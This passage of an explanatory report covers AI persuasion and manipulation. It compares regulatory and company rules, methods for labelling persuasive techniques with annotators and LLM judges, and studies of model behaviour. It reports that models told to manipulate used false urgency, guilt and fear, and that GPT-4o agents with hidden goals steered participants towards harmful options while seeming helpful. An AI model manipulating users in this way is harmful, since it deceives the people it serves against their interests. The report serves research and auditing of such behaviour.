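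The Spec also tells models to consider how users might feel on reflection. A model can point out that someone may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision. OpenAI says it is worried about paternalism, so this part of the Spec resembles Tsai's objection to taking over other people's decisions. Thezvi complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. OpenAI also says its models don't yet fully follow the new text.

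Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is more specific about means of persuasion. Claude may influence people with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and may appeal to their emotions or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not exploit psychological weaknesses, bypass someone's ability to reason, or create false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements. Claude should also take it as a warning sign if it wouldn't be comfortable telling people how it is influencing them, a test very similar to Breakey's sunlight test.

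These rules are about how Claude influences people, so they would forbid the subliminal therapy that the Commission allows. A business that builds a product on Claude can't order it to manipulate users against their interests, for example with false urgency or threats. But the rules apply to what Claude sincerely asserts, so writing a one-sided essay at a user's request isn't dishonest. When someone asks for help influencing a third person, Claude is supposed to weigh the possible harm.

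Thezvi thinks the new Model Spec has moved further from Claude's constitution, because OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. The difference matters under Klenk's definition of manipulation, because a model could follow every rule and still be indifferent to whether people saw the reasons for what it told them. A model with the character Anthropic hopes for would care about that, but nobody can yet confirm that training produces such a character.

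Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework governs the company's decisions about releasing models, not how Gemini should answer users. The September 2025 version added harmful manipulation to its *critical capability levels*, which are thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind has run experiments to measure this ability. The threshold depends on outcomes, so it doesn't specify which means of influence are permitted.

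### Two cases under all five texts

In the first case, an assistant gives a saver the accurate fee comparison from the retirement example, without mentioning that the fund's owner pays for recommendations or that a third fund charges only 0.1%.

In the second, an assistant gives a patient the measured warning about the migraine drug, which is frightening but accurate.

The table gives the likely verdicts. They are inferences, since none of the five texts discusses these exact cases.

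| Text | Hidden commission | Accurate warning | Closest philosophical account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Probably allowed, because the harm is small | Allowed | Trickery or pressure, with a harm test added |
| Code of Practice | Matters only as part of a large-scale risk | Matters only as part of a large-scale risk | None, since it assesses outcomes |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Conflicts with OpenAI's promises about ChatGPT, but unclear in other companies' products | Allowed if the patient remains free to decide | Hidden influence, with a concern about paternalism |
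| Anthropic's constitution | Forbidden if Claude knows about the commission and lets it shape the advice | Allowed as accurate and relevant | Trickery |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | None, since it assesses outcomes |

The hidden commission falls into the gap in the AI Act. The assistant isn't open about its objectives, so its reply doesn't match the European Commission's description of persuasion. But an authority would struggle to call the result significant harm, because the saver ends up £700 a year better off than before and only £100 a year worse off than with the cheapest fund.

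How the Model Spec applies depends largely on who runs the assistant. A fund company could build an assistant on an OpenAI model and explicitly instruct it to favour the company's fund. The saver would never see that instruction, though the value of honesty and transparency might still require the model to disclose the slant. The case against secrecy is clearer in ChatGPT, because OpenAI promises people "transparency into the important rules and reasons" behind its models' behaviour in its own products.

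Anthropic's constitution is the strictest in this case, but Claude can apply it only to what it knows. If the company hides the commission from Claude and gives it a list of funds that omits the cheapest, Claude can answer honestly and the saver will still get slanted advice, so rules for a model's conduct can't replace a duty on the company to disclose who pays it.

None of the texts forbids the accurate warning. They differ on the alarming version, which mentions the doubled risk but leaves out how small that risk is. Anthropic's constitution would forbid this version, whatever the patient did next, because its selective framing creates a false impression.

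Under the AI Act, whether the system was legal would depend on the consequences. If the patient stopped taking the drug and had a few more migraines, the harm probably wouldn't be significant. If the drug prevented epileptic seizures and stopping it could be fatal, the same warning might help to make the system illegal. Google DeepMind's framework would apply only if a model wrote such messages so well that someone could use it to frighten many people away from a treatment they needed.

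## Recognising argument types in text

Before anyone can apply any of these rules to an AI system, they have to find the relevant messages. An assistant can write far more in a day than people could read, so researchers usually label a small sample by hand and use it to train or test software that labels the rest. Mistakes at either stage distort the final count.

### Labelling messages step by step

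An auditor who wants to know how often a pension assistant hurries its users has to decide whether to label phrases, sentences, messages or whole conversations. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019) describes an early propaganda-detection contest with separate tasks for two of these units. In one, software had to mark the exact fragments of a news article that used a propaganda technique. In the other, it had to classify whole sentences, and a sentence counted as propaganda if it contained at least one such fragment.

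Labelling phrases shows which words justify a label, but people who agree that a sentence contains a technique may disagree about where the technique starts and ends. Labelling whole conversations can reveal patterns that no single message contains, such as a companion app that asks "Leaving already?" every night. The choice of unit also affects how common a technique appears. If an assistant has 100 conversations of ten replies each and mentions a deadline once in each conversation, it uses time pressure in 10% of its replies but in all of its conversations.

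The auditor then defines each category, ideally with borderline examples. For example, "The tax year ends on 5 April, so later payments count towards next year's allowance" mentions a deadline but is also useful information. Annotators will label it inconsistently unless the instructions specify whether it counts as an appeal to urgency.

The wording of a definition affects what annotators need to know before they can apply a label. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* defines false urgency as pressuring someone by emphasising limited time or creating a sense of scarcity, so emphasising a real deadline could fit the definition despite the name. But an appeal to fear has to exaggerate a real danger or invent one, so annotators can't apply that label without knowing how great the danger is.

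Many messages need more than one label. *YNU-HPCC at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) reports that when a fragment used two techniques, the contest organisers included it in the data twice, with one label each time. This made scoring simple, but it gave the same words two different right answers. Poungpeth and colleagues instead let their software list up to three techniques for each reply, with a quotation and a short justification for each. These labels are easier to check, but a long reply may well use a fourth technique, which the count will miss.

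When annotators disagree, they can discuss the message until they agree, take a majority vote, or average their scores. Poungpeth and colleagues' annotators discussed their disagreements, but when the team tested its software, they counted a label as correct if either annotator had used it. This makes the software look better because more labels count as correct. The original labels are worth keeping whatever the method, since disagreement about a message may show that a definition is vague.

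Finally, the auditor can train a classifier on the labelled messages or give the definitions to an *LLM judge*, a language model instructed to label text in place of a person. A classifier needs many labelled messages, while a judge may need only a few examples. The auditor needs to test either one on messages that were not used to build it.

### From propaganda contests to current tools

Many researchers still use the lists of propaganda techniques from the SemEval contests. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) asked teams to find the fragments of an article that used any technique and, in a separate task, to name the technique in fragments that the organisers had already marked. Teams mostly adapted the language-processing networks of the time. For example, the system in *syrapropa at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) combined two versions of the BERT network with a simpler statistical model and some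 hand-written rules to choose among 14 techniques. An auditor's job is harder than the naming task because nobody has marked the fragments in advance.

Researchers usually score such software with *F1*, the harmonic mean of *precision* and *recall*, which is low if either is low. Precision is the share of the software's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the real cases that it finds.

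Judged by F1 score, recognising individual techniques is still hard. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that highlights 23 techniques in news text. Across nine languages, its F1 averages 41.8 out of 100 when every label counts equally, but only 23.7 when every technique counts equally. The gap suggests that the tool does worse on rare techniques.

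Classifiers can also do poorly on common techniques. Piskorski and colleagues tested a simple classifier based on sequences of letters. In the Bulgarian texts, questioning someone's reputation was slightly more common than loaded language (393 cases against 363), but the classifier's F1 was 0.26 for questioning reputation and 0.60 for loaded language. A plausible reason is that loaded words often recur across texts, whereas a writer can cast doubt on someone in ordinary words.

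Language models can use more of the context. Even so, Piskorski and colleagues found only moderate results when they asked models to recognise the six broad headings in single sentences without training examples. *Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles* (2025) proposes asking the model to choose first among seven broad groups, then among the techniques within the chosen group. This gives the model fewer options to compare at once, though a wrong choice of group may rule out the right technique. These scores are not an upper limit on what the strongest current models can do, so auditors should test the particular judge model they will use for labelling.

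### A classifier trained on simulated debates

Human labels are expensive, and Ji, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling*, tried to do without them for training. They use four categories:

- Causal arguments explain or predict the consequences of an action.
- Empirical arguments rely on evidence, such as statistics, examples, anecdotes or sources.
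- Emotional arguments use provocative or impassioned language to express or evoke feelings.
- Moral arguments rely on ideas such as right and wrong, justice or duty.

The team started with 146 controversial topics and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write two opposing positions on each. Two AI agents then debated each topic eight times, under instructions to use or avoid one of the four strategies. Another agent checked each argument and could send it back for revision up to twice. This produced 11,420 arguments.

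Five copies of GPT-4o then rated whether each argument used each of the four strategies, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Each copy played a person of a different age, sex, race, education and political affiliation. The team averaged their ratings and trained RoBERTa, a much smaller language model from 2019, to predict the averages.

On new arguments, RoBERTa's scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.95 with GPT-4o's ratings, where 1 means both put the arguments in the same order. The correlation with human ratings was lower, at 0.61 to 0.73. For the human ratings, the researchers trained 355 college-educated people in the definitions, tested their understanding, and kept only arguments that at least three of them had rated.

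The human raters didn't agree well with each other. One person's ratings had an average correlation of 0.33 with the average of the other raters, compared with 0.51 for a single copy of GPT-4o. Ji and colleagues conclude that language models are the more reliable annotators, and the comparison supports this conclusion for this task. They also mention that the copies agreed with each other, but this is much weaker evidence because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, even when they play different people.

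A bigger concern is that the classifier may have learned what an AI system writes when told to be emotional, rather than what emotional arguments look like in general. It did transfer to real US presidential debates, where its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.57 to 0.62. It was much less sensitive on charity appeals, where arguments people had labelled as logical scored only 0.047 higher than other messages on its causal scale of 0 to 1.

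The classifier also recognised slippery-slope arguments as causal, scoring them 0.41 higher than other arguments. This is the right type, since a slippery slope is a claim about consequences, but a high causal score doesn't measure how likely those consequences are. A correlation shows only that the classifier ranks arguments in roughly the right order, so an auditor who wants to report that 20% of messages are emotional also needs a cutoff score above which a message counts as emotional.

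### Measuring agreement

Annotators can appear to agree very well just because most messages don't contain what they are looking for. Suppose two people read 1,000 messages looking for threats. Each flags 20, but only 10 messages are flagged by both. They still agree on 98% of the messages, because there are 970 that neither of them flagged.

| | B flags it | B doesn't flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
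| A flags it | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A doesn't flag it | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They gave the same answer for 980 messages, so their raw agreement is 98%. But if each had flagged 20 messages at random, they would still have agreed on about 96%. *Kappa* measures how far agreement exceeds this chance level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

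Chance agreement is the probability that both flag a message plus the probability that neither does, or 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608. Kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), which is about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each person had flagged 500 messages and they had still disagreed about 20, raw agreement would again be 98%, but kappa would be 0.96.

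This helps explain two very different agreement figures in Poungpeth and colleagues' audit. Two expert annotators labelled 53 AI replies using the scheme of 40 techniques. Their kappa was 0.847 when the team pooled the labels (a *micro-average*), but 0.597 when it calculated kappa for each technique and averaged the results (a *macro-average*).

In a sample of 53 replies, a rare technique may appear only once or twice. If each annotator flags one reply for threats, kappa for threats is 1 when they choose the same reply and about −0.02 when they choose different ones. The macro-average gives this unstable number as much weight as the kappa for logical appeals, which were common.

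The pooled figure can instead overstate agreement, because annotators can raise it just by knowing which techniques are common. Suppose two people independently apply one label to a random 70% of replies and another to a random 1%. Kappa for each label would be around 0, but their pooled kappa would be about 0.52. So 0.847 is a reasonable guide to agreement across the labels as a whole, but a poor one for any rare label, including most of those that would worry an auditor.

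Both figures may also be too high. Poungpeth and colleagues describe them as the result of discussions in which the annotators resolved their disagreements, and people agree more after such discussions. The same process with 65 Reddit comments gave 0.912 and 0.906, so the two averages can be close.

Ji and colleagues' raters agreed far less. Their average kappa was 0.148 on the five-point scale and 0.321 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how strongly an argument used a strategy, but 0.321 is still low for four such familiar categories.

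### Testing an LLM judge

Google DeepMind built a judge to detect eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false promises. To test it, the team collected 499 replies from 271 conversations, some of them simulated. Crowd-workers provided 5,401 labels, and experts and Google DeepMind researchers provided others.

On clear examples that university professors had labelled, the judge had an accuracy of 94.8%, a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 93.8%. The team also made a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, with up to 100 for each cue. This set contained no obvious negatives, and two people labelled each reply. On this set, the judge's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its precision to 69.9%.

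The harder set probably better represents the messages that a judge flags in practice, because an earlier version of the judge flagged every message in it. It is less representative of the many ordinary replies that no judge would mistake for manipulation.

Experts also labelled a few of the harder replies. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and laypeople. Google DeepMind suggests the judge has captured a more stable, if conservative, version of the cues. But 0.15 is barely better than chance, so when the judge and a person disagree about a hard case, these results give little reason to trust either.

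Poungpeth and colleagues chose their judge by testing 18 combinations of three models, two prompts and three randomness settings. They picked Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the models in the audit. If the reported measures have their usual meaning, at least one of the judge's labels was right for 98.1% of replies, but only 58.3% of its labels were right overall. The second figure may be slightly too low if the calculation assumed three labels for every reply. But the team chose the judge using the same 53 replies that it used to report these scores, which tends to inflate them.

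The judge also performed differently on human writing, getting at least one label right for only 73.3% of the Reddit comments. A comparison between AI and human text could therefore reflect differences in the judge's mistakes as well as differences in how people and models persuade.

Tests of simpler software on clear examples have the same weakness. Gong and colleagues showed people pairs of texts, one scored high on a persuasion dimension and one scored low, and asked which showed the feature more strongly. People agreed with the software in 86.2% of 289 comparisons. This is good evidence that the scores measure roughly what they should, but it doesn't show that the software can classify a text near the middle of the scale.

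### Correcting a count for the judge's mistakes

A judge with known error rates can still give a useful count. The calculation needs its *sensitivity*, the share of real cases it flags (another name for recall), and its *specificity*, the share of clean messages it correctly leaves alone. The messages it flags are a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

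*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) rearranges this into a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 10% of messages for false urgency, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 6.7%. In 1,000 messages, there are about 67 real cases, and the judge finds 53 of them. It also wrongly flags 47 of the other 933, so nearly half of its 100 flags are false alarms.

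The correction matters most for rare arguments. If the same judge flagged 6% of another assistant's messages, that assistant's true rate would be 1.3%. The first assistant would then be five times as pushy as the second, although the uncorrected figures suggest less than twice. At high rates, the uncorrected figure is too low, so an observed 30% implies a true rate of about 33%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the error rates from a *calibration set*, a sample that people have also labelled. The sample needs to be large because the estimated true rate is sensitive to specificity. In the example, the estimate would fall to 4.1% with a specificity of 0.93 and rise to 9.1% with a specificity of 0.97. Estimating specificity to within two percentage points takes roughly 450 clean messages.

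*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows one way to report this uncertainty. The researchers used a judge to decide whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On their calibration set, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. They then repeated the calculation 10,000 times, randomly redrawing the papers and error rates each time, and reported the range containing the middle 95% of results.

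*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is so inaccurate that its sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate shifts the corrected rate by ten points. The paper also describes an alternative that starts from the rate people found in the calibration set and adjusts it according to how much the judge's rate differs between that set and the remaining messages.

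The formula also cannot reveal missed cases when the judge flags nothing, because an observed rate of zero gives an estimated true rate of zero or less. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, a judge reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23.

*Catching One in Five* also warns against mixing units, and Google DeepMind's figures illustrate the problem with applying error rates for single cues to whole replies. If its results on the clear examples describe one pooled set, they imply a specificity of about 0.95 for each cue. A judge that checked for eight cues with that specificity and independent errors would wrongly flag about 31% of replies that contained none of them. But in one experimental condition, the judge flagged only 8.8% of all replies, so its errors must have overlapped heavily or been rarer in real conversations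 than on the test examples. Correcting that 8.8% would require error rates for whole replies, measured on the same kind of conversation.

Even a perfect correction only estimates how many messages the human annotators would have flagged. If their kappa is 0.49, labels from another pair of annotators might change both the judge's sensitivity and the assistant's true rate.

### What the text doesn't contain

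Even skilled annotators disagree about some messages because the text lacks facts they need. One such fact is whether the retirement fund's deadline is really Friday, which a judge with web search could check in the fund's published terms. Private facts are harder to check. If an assistant tells a man that he promised to help his sister move house, a judge could confirm it only by asking one of them or reading their messages. To find out whether a false claim was also a lie, an auditor would need records of what the assistant had read before making it.

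Omissions are even harder to spot, such as the poor ten-year record missing from the second retirement reply. The assistant's retrieval log would show that it had found the figures. Without a log, an auditor could ask a pensions expert to list what a saver should be told and compare the list with the reply. The auditor could also ask the assistant for the case against the fund. If it immediately gave the ten-year record, it had access to the figures, though this wouldn't explain why it left them out.

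The text also may not show who benefits from the advice. That evidence is in commission agreements, the hidden instructions a company gives its assistant, and what the developer rewarded during training. An auditor who can change those instructions could ask the same question many times, changing only the name of the sponsoring fund. If the recommendation changed to match the sponsor, that would be strong evidence that the sponsorship affected the advice. An outsider who can't change the instructions would need the company's cooperation or a regulator's power to demand documents.

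"You could lose your home" may usefully warn one borrower and terrify another who lost a home as a child. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that you can't tell a reader's existing attitudes from the text, and the same is true of most vulnerabilities. Earlier messages, anything the assistant has stored about the user, and what the user says about themselves would help, but collecting this information could seriously invade the user's privacy.

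Auditors can avoid some of that intrusion by inventing users who differ in only one respect. One might mention that his wife has just died, while another says only that he has had a quiet week. If the assistant tries harder to keep the widower talking, it is responding to his loss. Learning how a real widower would feel about those replies requires research with people who have agreed to take part.

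## What counts of argument types have shown about AI systems

Counting argument types measures an AI system's *propensity*, or how often it produces a given kind of argument, but not its efficacy, which depends on how people respond. Four recent studies count the arguments or tactics in AI output, and two also measure the effect on people against a control condition.

### Unprompted persuasion in everyday conversations

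In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers tell the model to persuade. In an April 2026 audit, Poungpeth and colleagues studied what models do without that instruction by simulating conversations in which someone wants information or advice. They took ten popular posts from each of four Reddit forums, covering marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of complicated things, and rewrote each post as a one-sentence question. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 answered the questions.

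A language model also played the user, in one of 15 styles such as venting, arguing or asking for facts. The answering model had only minimal instructions in half of the conversations and was told to be as persuasive as possible in the other half. Combining 40 questions, 15 styles, five models and two sets of instructions gave 6,000 conversations.

An LLM judge then looked for the scheme's 40 techniques and found at least one in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies that the models wrote under minimal instructions. Logical appeal appeared in 68.9% of replies. The next most common technique, framing (presenting information to stress its good or bad side), appeared in 34.3%.

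The models used encouragement in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% of replies overall. They also used more compliments, affirmation and appeals to positive emotion in these replies, and much less logical appeal. If the four topics produced similar numbers of replies, logical appeal appeared in about 40% of those about mental health, compared with 76% to 82% of those on the other topics.

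Poungpeth and colleagues think this change of tone is arguably appropriate, but they worry that constant affirmation could confirm harmful beliefs or discourage people from seeking professional help. Their count can't show how often that happens, because "You're right to be proud of getting out of bed today" and "You're right, your friends are all against you" both count as affirmation.

The models also differed in how often they used each type of argument. Claude Sonnet 4 used logical appeal 9.2 percentage points more often than the average for all five models, GPT-5 used framing 8.3 points more often, and Qwen3 appealed to positive emotion 11.1 points more often. Someone who told Qwen3 about their depression would probably get more emotional support, or more flattery, than someone who told Claude. Since all the models answered the same questions, the differences presumably come from how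 their developers trained them. Developers have since released newer models, which may differ again.

### Persuasion or ordinary explanation

The 99.96% rate seems to arise mostly because the scheme also covers ordinary explanation, not because models are almost always persuading people. Logical appeal was most common, at 82%, in answers to questions from the forum for simple explanations. Someone who asks why the sky is blue usually has no opinion to change, and a model that explains how air scatters light isn't taking a side. But a judge could fairly label the explanation a logical appeal because it gives reasons.

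Social proof is just as broad a category. Poungpeth and colleagues give, as an example of social proof, a reply telling a student with depression that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode, but the student might take this as comfort or as a fact.

The researchers acknowledge that a message can contain a technique without being persuasive. They could have tested how broadly the judge applies the labels by giving it texts that hardly anyone would call persuasion, such as recipes or instructions for resetting a router. If it had found techniques in nearly all of those too, the 99.96% figure would mean very little.

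The broad count is easier to defend than this suggests. In Hackenburg's experiments, models persuaded people best by giving them facts, so a reply that only explains something can still change someone's mind, and the wide definition counts that as persuasion. The judge also found no technique in over a third of the human comments that the team collected for comparison, so it wasn't labelling everything.

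The total is still useless for comparing assistants that all score about 100%. The mix of techniques is more informative, particularly when it changes. When told to persuade, the models used logical appeal in 77.4% of their replies, and framing rose by 18.4 percentage points, to about 53%. Reflective thinking, in which a model encourages the user to think a question through, fell from about 21% of replies to 3.7%.

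The same judge labelled answers to the same questions from the same models, so its mistakes probably distort this comparison less than they distort the totals. The judge listed at most three techniques for each reply, so if a reply contained more framing, reflective thinking might have dropped off the list while remaining in the text. But the fall in reflective thinking is large, and it makes sense because a model told to persuade people has little reason to invite second thoughts. The fall also suggests that experiments that tell models to persuade are a poor guide to the models' everyday behaviour.

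### The comparison with Reddit

To compare the models with people, Poungpeth and colleagues collected 372 of the most upvoted comments on the original Reddit posts. Only 63.4% of these comments contained a technique, and 22.6% contained a logical appeal. People appealed to negative emotions 10.3 percentage points more often than the models did, and to the experience of ordinary people 7.8 points more often. Threats were the only technique that people used and the models didn't.

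Some of this gap probably comes from the length and setting of the texts rather than from how people and models persuade. A one-line joke can be a top comment on Reddit, while chatbots tend to write several organised paragraphs, which leave more room for techniques. The models also had follow-up questions to answer, whereas the commenters were mostly reacting to a post. Comparing texts of similar length would have been fairer. The judge was also less reliable on the human comments.

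The difference seems unlikely to make AI-written misinformation easy to detect, although Poungpeth and colleagues suggest it might. Nearly a quarter of the human comments contained a logical appeal, so finding one is weak evidence of who wrote a text. A propagandist could also ask the model for angry anecdotes instead of logical appeals.

### Manipulative cues and their effects

In a 2026 study, Google DeepMind researchers tested a model on real people and counted a narrower set of tactics. They looked for eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, maligning an out-group, encouraging people to doubt the sources around them, and encouraging them to doubt their own perception.

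The 10,101 participants lived in the UK, the US or India, and each did one of three tasks. In the public policy task, they considered a proposal such as letting police use live facial recognition. In the finance task, they divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health task, they chose between two fictitious supplements, one of which promised stronger or faster results but carried more risk.

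Within each task, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions. In two, people talked with an AI model instructed to steer them towards one option. One set of instructions told the model to use manipulative cues, and the other gave it only the goal. In the third condition, people read flip cards that argued for one option, without any AI.

The table gives the main results, with percentages calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" applies to people who began on the opposite side from the model or cards. "Became more certain" applies to everyone else and means they moved at least half of the remaining distance towards full agreement.

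| Result | Told to use cues | Given only the goal | Flip cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: replies with at least one cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: became more certain | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: gave up bonus money for the cause | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: became more certain | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: invested bonus money | 62% | 60% | 52% |
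| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: became more certain | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: paid for a trial with bonus money | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The AI had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health. In the health task, the model given only a goal increased people's certainty less often than the flip cards did. The health cards may have been unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from a focus group. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful in this task, perhaps because its safeguards made it stick closely to the information it was given.

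People could talk to the model but could only read the flip cards, so the gap between the two doesn't measure manipulation. Comparing the two sets of AI instructions is more useful. In the policy conversations, the model used cues in more than three times as many replies when instructed to, but it was hardly any more persuasive. None of the four policy outcomes, which also included signing a petition, differed significantly between the two sets of instructions.

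The cues may still have had an effect. For changing sides, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 3 percentage points in favour of the plain goal to 9 points in favour of the cues. The instructions may also have changed other things about the replies, such as how many facts they contained.

Telling the model to manipulate made people more certain in both the finance and health tasks, and it made more people change sides in the health task. Those were the only significant differences between the two sets of instructions among the study's 12 comparisons, and none were in people's behavior.

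The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had tested their judge only on that topic. The finding that more cues needn't mean more influence therefore comes from just one of the three topics, and nobody knows how many more cues the model used where the manipulative instructions had more effect.

### Why fear and guilt may only seem to backfire

The researchers also checked whether particular cues correlated with changes in belief or behaviour. The latest version of the paper corrects a data-filtering error that affected this analysis. In the corrected results, people were less likely to move towards the model's position if the model had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to if it had maligned an out-group or made them doubt the information around them.

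The researchers didn't randomly assign the cues, so the results don't establish that guilt backfires or that scapegoating works. Suppose one participant agrees with the model after two messages, while another keeps replying that high-speed rail is a waste of money. If the model tries guilt only on the second person, guilt will be correlated with failure even if it makes that person slightly more sympathetic to the model's position.

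The topic could also create a correlation between maligning an out-group and persuading people. A model arguing about private schools can easily malign an out-group by complaining about a wealthy minority. If people were also more willing to change their minds about school taxes than about trains, maligning would appear to work even if it had no effect.

Some of the correlations may also be due to chance, because the researchers tested several cues against four outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. Researchers could better test the effect of guilt by telling the model to use it in some conversations, chosen at random, and avoid it in the others, while keeping the topic and the number of facts similar.

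### Differences between countries and simulated users

Results from India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health tasks, for example, Indian participants were less likely to gain certainty but more likely to commit to an action or spend their bonus. The researchers conclude that tests of AI manipulation in one country may not apply to another.

That is sensible advice, but the comparison combined people who had talked to the AI with people who had read flip cards. Indian participants might have been more willing to sign a petition whatever they had read, and the petitions were about different policies in each country. Measuring how much the AI added in each country would give a clearer answer.

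The researchers also ran the policy conversations with language models playing the participants. The judge found cues in 64.5% of replies when the model was told to use them and in 22.3% when it was given only the goal. Both rates were more than twice those with real people. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to how simulated participants behave, though they could also give the model more aggressive instructions when no real person would read the replies. Either way, the difference is a reason for caution about Poungpeth and colleagues' figures, since all their users were simulated.

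In a further set of simulated conversations, the model was told only to help the participant decide, and the share of replies with manipulative cues fell to 1.9%. Techniques from the 40-item scheme, by contrast, appeared in nearly every unprompted reply. Most of the difference probably comes from what the two schemes count, so a headline about how often AI "persuades" or "manipulates" means little without the list of categories used.

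### Agents with a hidden goal

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could steer people towards options that the researchers had designed to be bad, whereas the options Google DeepMind's model argued for might have been reasonable. The 233 participants imagined buying something, such as a fitness tracker, or dealing with an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that didn't exist and a cheap device with an expensive subscription, and the harmful ways of coping included self-blame.

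The participants rated the options, talked with a GPT-4o agent for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three agents. The neutral agent tried to help. The second had a hidden goal, with 100 points for getting the participant to choose a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the good one. The third had the same goal and a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature.

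| Result | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases: found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Purchases: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
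| Emotional problems: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotional problems: found the agent helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Emotional problems: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The figures in the table come from the paper's results section and match the effect sizes reported there. The abstract gives different figures for harmful purchases, 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the hidden goal.

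The hidden goal clearly made a difference, but the list of strategies didn't lead more people to switch to harmful options. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm. This is good evidence that a dishonest company wouldn't need expertise in psychology to write harmful instructions for its chatbot.

This result is much weaker evidence that the strategies don't matter. The agent without the list was also given the participant's personality traits and instructed to consider the person's vulnerabilities and choose a strategy before each reply. GPT-4o's training data presumably included plenty about flattery and guilt trips. The researchers report how often the agent with the list used each strategy, but not how often the other one did, so the two agents may have behaved similarly.

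The study is also small, with an average of 39 people in each of its six groups. Judging by the ratings, the list may have helped the agent with purchases and hurt it with emotional problems, but this difference could be real or due to who happened to be in each group. Nobody bought anything, and people may think less carefully about an imaginary fitness tracker than about one they have to pay for.

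The counts can still help people decide what to look for. The agent with the list relied heavily on pleasant talk, which the researchers call pleasure induction. It made up 45.8% of the agent's strategy use in emotional conversations and 29.8% in conversations about purchases. Guilt trips made up only 5.1% and 2.4%, and urgency 0.3% and 3.0%. Most of the people the agent misled thought it was helpful. A judge looking only for the eight cues in Google DeepMind's study would probably have missed most of what the agent did, because pleasant talk isn't one of them.

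### What happened when consultants challenged GPT-4

The agents in these experiments were told to influence people. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and their colleagues instead studied people using GPT-4 for ordinary work. Staff at Boston Consulting Group used the model to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment, according to Walsh in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. Walsh reports that 72 consultants tried to check the model's answers, in conversations totalling 4,339 prompts. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, which is probably everyone in the study, including those who didn't check.

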